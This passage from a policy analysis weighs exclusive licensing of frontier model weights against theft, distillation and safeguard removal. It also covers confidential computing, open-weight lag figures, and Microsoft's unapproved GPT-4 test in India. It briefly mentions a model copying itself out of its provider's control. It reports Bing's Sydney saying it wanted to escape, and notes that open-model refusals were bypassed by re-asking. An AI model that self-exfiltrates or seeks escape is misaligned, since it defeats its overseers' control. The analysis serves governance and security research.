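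Averaging the holders' security levels would be misleading. If a developer has reached SL3 but its partner only SL2, a cybercrime syndicate can target the partner instead. At SL3, RAND asks that the supply chain be as secure as the organisation itself. Its SL4 measures include vetting investors, which is awkward for developers whose cloud partners are also among their largest investors.

### How secure are developers in 2026?

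In a 2024 report, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Gekker and colleagues, several of whom worked on that report, estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three years by spending their own money. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and to require help from national security agencies. Their paper discloses that some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit if developers followed their recommendations. The estimates don't show that any company has reached any of these levels.

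Anthropic's 2026 risk reports describe protection against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), this protection does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some other developers have made no public security commitments.

The EU's AI Act sets a legal minimum by requiring providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect those models against unauthorised access, release and theft, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. An accompanying code of practice calls for independent testing, simulated attacks and protection against insiders. It also covers the risk that a model copies itself out of the provider's control.

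The number of holders probably matters most against moderately capable attackers. One company might stop a criminal group, a disgruntled employee or a less capable state where another might not. An amateur would fail at any large cloud company. A state that could get into all of them would probably also get into the developer, so refusing a second or third partner would do little to stop it. Such a state also has alternatives to theft, such as large-scale distillation, which means training on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) cites US agencies as saying that six China-based companies extracted abilities from US models this way.

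Know-how is harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for RAND, extends the five levels to the techniques that developers use to improve their models. A company can confine weights to a few servers, but these techniques also exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can reveal one in conversation. The report emphasises compartmentalisation as a remedy, so that few people know the whole method.

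An exclusive licence that includes research methods, as Microsoft's did, may therefore create a larger security problem than one that includes only weights. The partner cannot lock away what its engineers have learned, or delete it when the licence ends, so limiting the number of partners matters more for methods than for weights. A developer could also license its weights without sharing its methods, although someone who studies the weights can still work out some of the methods.

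### One partner, many copies

The formula counts companies, but a thief needs only one copy of the weights. One company may have many copies, because a popular model runs on many machines, often on several continents.

During training, model weights keep changing and stay in a few tightly managed clusters, but after release, finished copies spread across rented machines and remain in memory for long periods (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*). A company that takes a licence to serve customers therefore adds the more exposed kind of copy.

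Exclusivity does little to reduce the number of these copies. For the same number of customer requests, one partner needs roughly as many machines as three partners who share the work. Exclusivity does remove the company-wide risks that each extra partner would add, such as a corrupt administrator with access to every site. Suppose that each company adds a 1% yearly risk of this sort, that each data centre adds 0.1%, and that serving the model takes 30 data centres in total. Leaving aside the developer's own risk, the yearly chance of theft would be 3.9% with one partner and 5.8% with three. Tripling the number of partners raises the risk by only about half because the number of data centres stays the same.

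A developer that wants fewer copies could use the contract to cap the number of sites. Three partners with two well-guarded data centres each would hold the weights in six places, while an exclusive partner with no such cap might hold them in 60. A cap would slow service for distant customers and might prevent it for those whose data must stay in their own country.

The number of sites also affects one of the more promising defences, a strict limit on how fast data can leave a building, because the limit would have to hold at every site that has the full weights. Frontier weights can take up terabytes, so such a limit would slow a thief down. At one megabyte a second, two terabytes would take about 23 days to copy, which gives guards time to notice. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about whether such limits work and whether they would harm legitimate use.

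### Could the host take the weights itself?

Most of these defences are meant to stop outsiders or individual employees, but the company that owns the machines might itself want the weights. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights are no more secure than its compute providers, the companies that supply its computers.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. In the version then in force, Anthropic promised strong protection against several kinds of attacker, including "corporate espionage teams". Claude was available in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and had just become available through Microsoft's, so Habryka inferred that copies of the weights were in many of these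 companies' data centres. He argued that a senior executive at one of them could give an espionage team physical access to a machine and have someone alter the records, and that a competent team with unlimited access to the hardware could extract the weights without too much difficulty. The inference about copies is weakest for Microsoft, which may only resell access to Claude.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applies the same security standard everywhere it deploys its models, including cloud environments, and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later said that a May 2025 update to the policy, which excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was outside the policy's scope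 and doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

Much of the dispute was about who counts as an insider. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Habryka thought most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that this reading would exclude 50 to 100 people. If the term also covered people at the cloud companies, the number might be 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, but offered to press for clearer wording.

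Clinton's first reply, that the same standard applies everywhere, does not show that the standard would stop the owner of the building. Habryka did not show that the theft was feasible either, and he called it unlikely. He guessed there was a 6% chance that any of the three cloud companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. A company that was caught would face lawsuits, possible criminal charges and the loss of customers who trust it with their secrets.

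Cloud companies also have technical defences against their own staff. AWS says it designed its Nitro servers with no mechanism for employees to read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. This is good evidence that an ordinary administrator could not read the data, but weaker evidence that a well-equipped team able to take the hardware apart could not. It is also unclear how far this evidence applies to Bedrock, where AWS itself runs the accounts that contain the models.

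Habryka's argument applies to any developer that rents its computers, so it supports using fewer hosts whether or not they have a licence. But a licence also changes the host's motives. Microsoft had little reason to steal models it could already use and alter under contract, while a rival that hosts a model without such rights has more to gain. A broad exclusive licence might therefore reduce the risk of theft by the partner, but only because the developer has already handed over most of what the partner might have stolen.

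### Protecting weights from the machine's owner

Better hardware could let a developer use another company's machines with less trust in that company. The leading method is confidential computing, which keeps a program and its data inside a protected area of the processor. In a typical design, the developer sends encrypted weights to the machine. The machine then produces a cryptographic proof, called an attestation, that it is genuine and is running the approved software. The developer's system releases the decryption key only after checking this proof. The host's administrators can keep the machine running without being able to read the protected area.

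The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. By 2026, OpenAI was working on it with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, according to Gekker and colleagues. Google has promised a version for the OpenAI models on its cloud.

The protection is still incomplete. Jain and colleagues report that confidential computing currently restricts which programs can read an AI chip's memory but does not encrypt its contents, so someone with physical access to the chip might still recover the weights. Every machine that handles the weights has to support the protection, since one that doesn't can expose them. The method also slows responses by roughly 10 to 20%, so most companies run their models without it. Jain and colleagues are promoting a defence of their own, which scrambles the arrangement of the weights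 in memory, but they say it only makes theft more expensive. It also assumes that the developer controls the software that runs the model, which may be true when the developer rents machines but not when the partner runs the service.

Someone also has to vouch for the hardware. Gekker and colleagues point out that the industry has no common standard for attestation and that the hardware maker usually controls the keys by default. Amazon and Google design some of their own AI chips, so a developer that uses those chips may have to rely on its host to prove that the host cannot see the weights.

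Secrecy can also hinder other safety work. Gekker and colleagues write that the obstacles to confidential computing include a lack of monitoring tools and uncertainty about how to investigate an incident without looking inside the protected area. Developers and hosts would need to build misuse monitoring into the protected software from the start, or accept that they will see less of what customers do.

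A more ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside. It would have no general-purpose operating system and would communicate only through a narrow channel for requests and answers. Gekker and colleagues think a complete module is probably several years from production, and cite estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone.

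If such modules worked, the number of partners would affect the risk of theft much less, because a partner could run the model without ever having a copy it could read. The modules would suit partners like Amazon, which host a model for customers. They would be much less useful under a licence like Microsoft's, because a partner that wants to retrain a model or build new versions needs to do more with the weights than run them.

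## How long does restricting the weights delay others?

Keeping a frontier model's weights secret usually delays everyone else by a few months. By one general measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 performed about as well as the best closed model had three months earlier. For cybersecurity, 2026 estimates of the lag range from four to seven months. Good security stops people from copying the weights, but other companies can still build equally capable models. An exclusive licence can therefore at most delay others, and only if it prevents a leak.

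### How a capability spreads without a theft

No licence over a model's weights can stop rivals from training comparable models of their own. On 13 October 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which tied Anthropic's six-week-old Claude Fable 5.1 on an index that combines many benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI). Google keeps Gemini's weights closed too, so it can still cut off a user who misuses the model. More control is lost when an open-weight developer catches up, because anyone can then download a comparably capable model.

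Another route is distillation, or training on another model's outputs. Developers often legitimately distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but some rivals distil other companies' models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which could pass for a programmer's ordinary use. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

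Moonshot's Kimi models now lead the open-weight field, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of their ability came from copying Claude.

An exclusive licence doesn't prevent distillation, because a distiller needs only an account with access to the model. It might make a distillation campaign slightly easier to detect. If three clouds host the same model, a distiller can split its accounts among them, so each host sees only part of the pattern. A single host would see all of it if it monitored usage.

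### How far behind open weights are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures. For each major open-weight release, it measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first scored as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models released at different times. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

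The lag hasn't shrunk steadily. On the same index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists average lags of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI compares the May gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

There are two main estimates of how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Based on its own tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's cyber index gave six to seven months.

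| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | Average of the leaders | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| AISI's cyber tests, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | Open-weight models generally | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Epoch's cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
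| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December | Raschka |

The estimates differ partly because the lag was measured on different dates. The same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 64 to 93 days behind because a month passed without a better open-weight model appearing.

The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be closer to the truth. General ability is also a poor guide to dangerous ability. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's index, but when British and American government testers examined its hacking skills in July, it scored 32.2%, while the top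 US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release, and developers often have the model for some time before then. A thief who took the weights straight after training would therefore be further ahead of open-weight models than the published lags imply. However, many people who can download a large model lack the hardware to run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

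### What a prevented leak is worth

If an equal open-weight model will arrive anyway, preventing a leak protects the public only until then. A simple estimate of the benefit is

expected exposure avoided = chance that exclusivity averts a leak × months until an equal open-weight model arrives.

Suppose an exclusive licence prevents a leak that had a 10% chance of happening on release day, and an equally capable open-weight model arrives six months later. The licence then avoids an expected 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 months of exposure, or about 18 days. With Kimi's lag of 64 days, it would avoid about six days.

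Few leaks would happen on the first day. If the same 10% risk is spread evenly over the six months, the average leak comes halfway through and leaves only three months of exposure, so the benefit halves.

The result also depends heavily on what the developer would have done instead. Every row of the table uses an assumed six-month lag. The last two rows reuse the invented yearly theft risks of 2% for the developer and 3% for each partner, and treat theft as equally likely at any time.

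| Alternative to the exclusive licence | Leak risk that the licence averts | Expected exposure avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights on release day | Nearly 100% | Nearly 6 months |
| An arrangement with a 10% leak risk on release day | 10 percentage points | 18 days |
| An arrangement with a 10% leak risk spread over six months | 10 percentage points | 9 days |
| License to three careful partners | 2.9 percentage points over six months | Just under 3 days |
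| Keep the weights in-house | None; the licence adds 1.5 points | None; the licence adds about 1 day |

An exclusive licence preserves almost all of the delay that publishing the weights would eliminate, but it delays others only a few days longer than licensing to three careful partners would. That difference would be larger if partners were much less secure than assumed here, but the risk of theft would have to be many times higher before the choice between one partner and three mattered as much as the choice between licensing and publishing.

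An average delay of a few days can still matter, because it combines a large chance of no delay with a small chance of a long one. In the 10% example, the licence makes no difference nine times out of ten, but one time in ten it prevents criminals from using the model without safeguards for six months. The value of that depends on how much harm they could do in that time. The estimate also leaves out two opposing effects. A state that steals weights would probably keep them to itself, which exposes the public to one new holder instead of thousands. But rivals that obtained leaked weights could study them and distil from them without limit, which might also help them catch up faster with the next model.

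### What Mythos Preview's head start achieved

A short delay is most valuable when people can use it to remove the danger. Software is the clearest example, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw that a company has repaired, however capable the attacker's model. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed models.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme that offered up to $100 million in credits for securing important software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public with safeguards. The selected organisations therefore had a head start of about nine weeks.

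Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better than earlier ones at finding flaws.

Attackers had to wait more than nine weeks for a comparable model without safeguards. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) prematurely argued in June that restriction no longer made much difference. The best open-weight model for hacking at the time was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. AISI found it comparable to closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it significantly less capable than the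 strongest closed US models.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer, scoring 160 on Epoch's cyber index against Mythos Preview's 165. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai kept to its timetable, defenders had nearly five months before anyone could download a model almost as good as Mythos Preview.

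They found and fixed many vulnerabilities in the first two months. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

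It is harder to tell how much of this required Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as long. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had already scanned it with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Much of the value of the head start may therefore have come from the money and the deadline.

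Even after defenders find a flaw and write the fix, users stay exposed until the update reaches their machines, and the published fix shows attackers where to look. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working attacks from eight of them. Open-weight models can now do this too. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working one-click attacks. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who finds hundreds of bugs during a head start but takes months to deliver the repairs could end up worse off.

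Some people doubt that the delay was needed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold and that little had visibly changed over a month after its release. A few weeks later, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people named "Black October", Lambert revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). The 30 October post largely stood by the claim, but Lambert admitted to being nervous about it.

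One weakness of Lambert's comparison is that defenders had already been working with Mythos Preview and similar models for months when GLM-5.3's weights came out. September could have been quiet because the danger had been exaggerated or because the head start had worked. Black October is ambiguous too, since a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first. The head start probably did some good, because Mozilla alone fixed hundreds of bugs that attackers could have used a model like GLM-5.3 to look for. The number of attacks it prevented is unknown.

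Project Glasswing also differed from an exclusive licence in that Anthropic restricted the weights but let many organisations use the model, including Mozilla, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and AWS. A licence that let only one cloud company offer a new model could have kept most of these defenders out during the months when access was most useful. To prevent this, the developer would have to reserve the right to give outside security teams early access and avoid the kind of parity clause that FTC staff found, which can stop a developer from launching a model anywhere before its partner does.

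### Does restriction drive users to less governed models?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting weights can make things worse, because people who can't get a restricted model turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers or smuggled hardware, where oversight is weaker than it would be if they had a legitimate option. The argument is about restriction "without governed alternatives", and Gomes accepts that monitored access at subsidised prices would keep more users where someone can audit them.

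Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but little of it concerns model weights. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employers had prohibited. Those tools may often have been closed models such as ChatGPT.

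Some people would choose an open-weight model even if every closed model were available to anyone through an API, either because it can cost less or because they need to keep their data on their own machines. One of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

The case against publishing weights is that people can easily remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200, and another that needed only about a hundred training examples. Often no retraining is needed. AISI says safeguards hardly hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A security consultant told Axios that hackers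 on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with attacks (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

Gomes concedes the point about removal but replies that closed models share the flaw when their developers let customers fine-tune them, as researchers showed with ChatGPT for under a dollar. But a provider can close that customer's account, whereas nobody can cut off someone who has downloaded the weights. This difference seems decisive for the most capable models. Publishing a stronger model would give unsupervised users a better model and leave them just as unsupervised.

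Gomes would answer with controls built into chips, so that the hardware could verify what a published model was doing. These controls would have to cover the many chips already in use, and none yet exist at that scale.

Defenders benefit from open weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different defenders, because an AI company can put a downloaded model to work within hours and most hospitals can't.

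Under exclusive licensing, the displacement argument is mainly about how widely the developer and its partner sell access. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the chips that AI models need. A single cloud partner will usually cover fewer countries than three would, so customers whose data must stay in their own country have more reason to download an open-weight model. A partner that reserves the model for its own products would drive away even more users, though the same number of companies would hold the weights.

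## Can a developer make its partner follow safety rules?

A developer can write safety rules into a licence, but it has few ways to enforce them against a partner that already holds the weights and supplies the developer's computers. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. No penalty appears in the published accounts. An exclusive licence leaves the developer only one partner to supervise, but tends to make that partner harder to punish.

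### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI called their joint body the Deployment Safety Board. In a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one would trigger a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably includes use in a Microsoft product. Staff told the board in writing what risks they had found and how they had reduced them, drawing on adversarial testing and, "as appropriate", third-party evaluations.

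After the joint board reviewed the model, Microsoft alone reviewed the finished product built with it. A product can be safer than the bare model because it adds filters and instructions, or riskier because, for example, it connects the model to the web. When Microsoft described this process, it didn't mention any penalty for a company that skipped the joint review, or say whether a small test on live users counted as a release.

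### What happened in India

Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" with Indian users in late 2020. The chatbot's code name was Sydney. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI shared the future GPT-4 with Microsoft, which began exploring how to build it into Bing.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. According to the version of the story republished by the NZ Herald, Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft did this without the safety board's approval, and the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

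Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, replied that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. In its summit paper, however, Microsoft dated the joint board's processes to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed. That seems to conflict with Shaw's mention of a predecessor, although the companies may simply have reorganised the board.

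Microsoft later dropped the denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, against OpenAI's advice, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam of a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Shaw's denial may have been an honest mistake, since Microsoft had run older chatbots in India under the same code name. But if some OpenAI employees could only suspect which model Indian users were talking to, OpenAI had limited knowledge of what its partner was doing.

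OpenAI's directors, who were a separate group from the safety board, seem to have learned of the test by chance. According to the New Yorker, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, an employee pulled the director Tasha McCauley aside after a meeting to ask about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that the director Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one.

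The accounts conflict over who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam writes that OpenAI's leadership did not hear of it at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. If Microsoft hid the test, OpenAI needed more information about its partner's systems, but that would have changed little if OpenAI's executives knew and kept quiet. Either way, Kokotajlo's account suggests that the joint board did not act once it had the facts, so a lack of information was not the only problem.

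The safety board came up again in May 2026, when Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Campbell had worked on an OpenAI safety team and left after the company dissolved it. Campbell thought the model in the Indian test had itself posed little risk, which is plausible, since GPT-4 was released to the public a few months later without causing any known catastrophe. The blogger thezvi sees a more lasting effect, because the idea of Sydney entered the training data of later models, though the best-known Sydney conversations date from the public launch in 2023. Either way, an approval rule has to work before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, so a partner that skips the review of even a harmless model shows that the rule can be bypassed.

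The trial also produced evidence that OpenAI tried to avoid the process. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a deployment safety review, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. Their paid expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are right, the joint board had trouble getting either company to follow its rules.

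### Bing Chat

Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot to a limited set of users in February 2023. OpenAI had warned that the service was not ready, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Within days the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it was in love with him and that it wanted to escape from the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have had similar trouble months earlier. Microsoft therefore had some warning of the problem, whichever model those users were talking to.

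The two companies had divided the work. According to Microsoft's summit paper, testers working with OpenAI attacked the model extensively, and Microsoft's own team then tested the product over many rounds. Microsoft also measured faults in the product, such as "ungrounded" answers, which Microsoft (2023) defined as statements that search results and other input sources do not support. It chose the filters, the instructions that guided the model and the pace of the release. OpenAI could advise on the launch date, but the evidence suggests it had no veto, or did not use one.

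After the bad publicity, Microsoft limited conversations to five inputs each and 50 messages a day. The model had gone wrong mostly in long conversations, so the cap quickly reduced the misbehavior without fixing its cause. OpenAI could not have imposed the cap because Microsoft ran the service. A partner that operates a model can often repair a fault faster than the developer could, if it wants to.

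### Rules a developer can put in the licence

Use conditions limit what the partner may do with the model, but when the partner runs its own copy, the developer may learn of a breach only from a whistleblower or a newspaper. Restricting access to the weights helps because it leaves fewer people to watch for theft or unauthorised retraining. In 2023 only a few teams at Microsoft had access to the weights and code of OpenAI's models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lokmat Times summarised. However, a product team without access to the weights can still launch something unsafe with the model.

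A rule requiring approval before release failed in India because no technical control enforced it. Microsoft had the model on its own machines and could connect it to Bing without the board's approval. With confidential computing, a developer could withhold the decryption key until the board approved. But the partner needs a working model before then to build and test its product, so the developer would have to tie each key to one system. Moving the model from an internal test to a public website would then require a new key. This might work with a partner that only hosts the model, but it is unlikely to work with one that has the right to retrain it.

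A developer can also demand an audit, in which it or a third party inspects the partner's logs and systems. But the partner produces those logs and owes its own customers confidentiality, so the auditor may not see everything. With annual audits, the developer would learn of a test like the Indian one about six months after it started, on average, if at all.

A developer can check whether a partner's safeguards match its own by opening an ordinary account with the partner, sending the same few hundred dangerous requests to both services and comparing the refusals. This test misses any version that the partner has made for its own staff or for a large customer. The partner may also do more than the licence requires. Microsoft built content filters into the service through which it sold OpenAI's models. It also switched on its safety system by default for the Llama 2 models on its platform,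 although anyone could download Meta's weights and run them without that system.

Safeguards need frequent updates as users find ways around them. A developer can change its own service within hours, whereas a partner has to receive the update, test it and install it. Microsoft's separate product review is a sensible precaution, but it would lengthen this delay. A fix may also fail on a version that the partner has retrained. Commercial interest speeds up some updates. Fortune (2023) reported that when Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, it promised that Bing would benefit as OpenAI improved the model. A partner has less reason to hurry with an update that only makes the model refuse more.

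A developer's last resort is to suspend or end the licence, but the partner's copy keeps working until the partner deletes it. Some licences are designed to outlast the developer, as Satya Nadella has said Microsoft's was. A developer could instead threaten to withhold its next model, but Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models run through 2032, so OpenAI could breach their agreement by withholding one.

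### When a threat is credible

A partner has a financial reason to obey a rule when

chance that the developer detects a breach × loss that the developer then imposes > gain from the breach.

Suppose that breaking the safety rules would let the partner launch a product a month early, that this is worth $30 million to the partner, and that the developer would discover the breach 30% of the time. To deter the breach, the partner's loss if caught would have to exceed $100 million. Fines of that size are possible between companies this large, and the partner would also risk its reputation. But the developer has to be willing to start the dispute. In 2022 OpenAI depended on Microsoft's machines, so a serious dispute would have endangered OpenAI's own service.

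A breakdown in relations would hurt the partner too. By early 2023 Microsoft was licensing OpenAI's technology for Bing, Azure, Office and Windows, all of which would have suffered. This mutual dependence probably discourages extreme behaviour, such as openly selling a model for a forbidden purpose. It does much less to deter small breaches, such as an unapproved test, because neither company will risk the whole partnership over one. A contract could deal with these breaches with smaller, automatic penalties, such as a fixed payment or a month's delay in receiving the next model. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has announced any such term.

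### "Appropriate safety guardrails"

The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contains the best-known safety condition in any licence to frontier weights. Microsoft's rights extend to models and products built after artificial general intelligence is achieved, with "appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not explain the phrase, so the condition's effect is unclear.

On one reading, Microsoft must put safety measures around any such model it uses. That would be an ordinary use condition, with the weaknesses already described. On another reading, OpenAI could lawfully withhold a model that the licence otherwise covers until suitable measures exist. This would be far more valuable, because the developer has the most control before it hands over the weights.

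The announcement also doesn't assign anyone to decide whether guardrails are appropriate, though it assigns an expert panel to confirm that OpenAI has reached AGI. If the companies disagreed about guardrails, the outcome might depend on what happens to the model in the meantime. A clause that lets the developer withhold the weights until the dispute ends would protect the public better than one that lets the partner use them immediately.

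The companies wrote more specific terms elsewhere in the same agreement. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone has declared it, the resulting models are subject to thresholds on computing power, which both companies can measure. A safety condition could similarly name the tests a model must pass, who runs them and how long the partner must wait for the results. The confidential contract may contain such details. On the public evidence, the guardrails clause shows that the companies discussed safety, but not that OpenAI could enforce anything.

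### Is one partner easier to supervise?

Supporters of exclusivity can point out that a developer with one partner has one contract to enforce and one set of systems to understand. A joint board is practical, and the developer's staff get to know the partner's staff. With several partners, the developer has to negotiate the same safeguards with each one and may end up with different terms. Customers who dislike monitoring can then choose the host that monitors least, which gives every host a reason to monitor less.

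The Indian test counts against this argument, because Microsoft and OpenAI had almost all the recommended arrangements. They had one partnership and a joint board that was about a year old, and OpenAI had reportedly given its advice beforehand. But this is a single case, and no breach by one of several partners is documented well enough to compare with it. Companies rarely publicise such breaches, and this one became public largely because former employees talked.

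Whether one partner is safer than several depends on how much exclusivity worsens that partner's behaviour. Suppose each of three partners has a 5% chance of seriously breaking the rules in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single partner that is equally well behaved. Three partners would be safer only if exclusivity made the single partner almost three times as likely to break the rules, perhaps because it knew the developer depended on it too much to punish it. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how much dependence changes a partner's behaviour.

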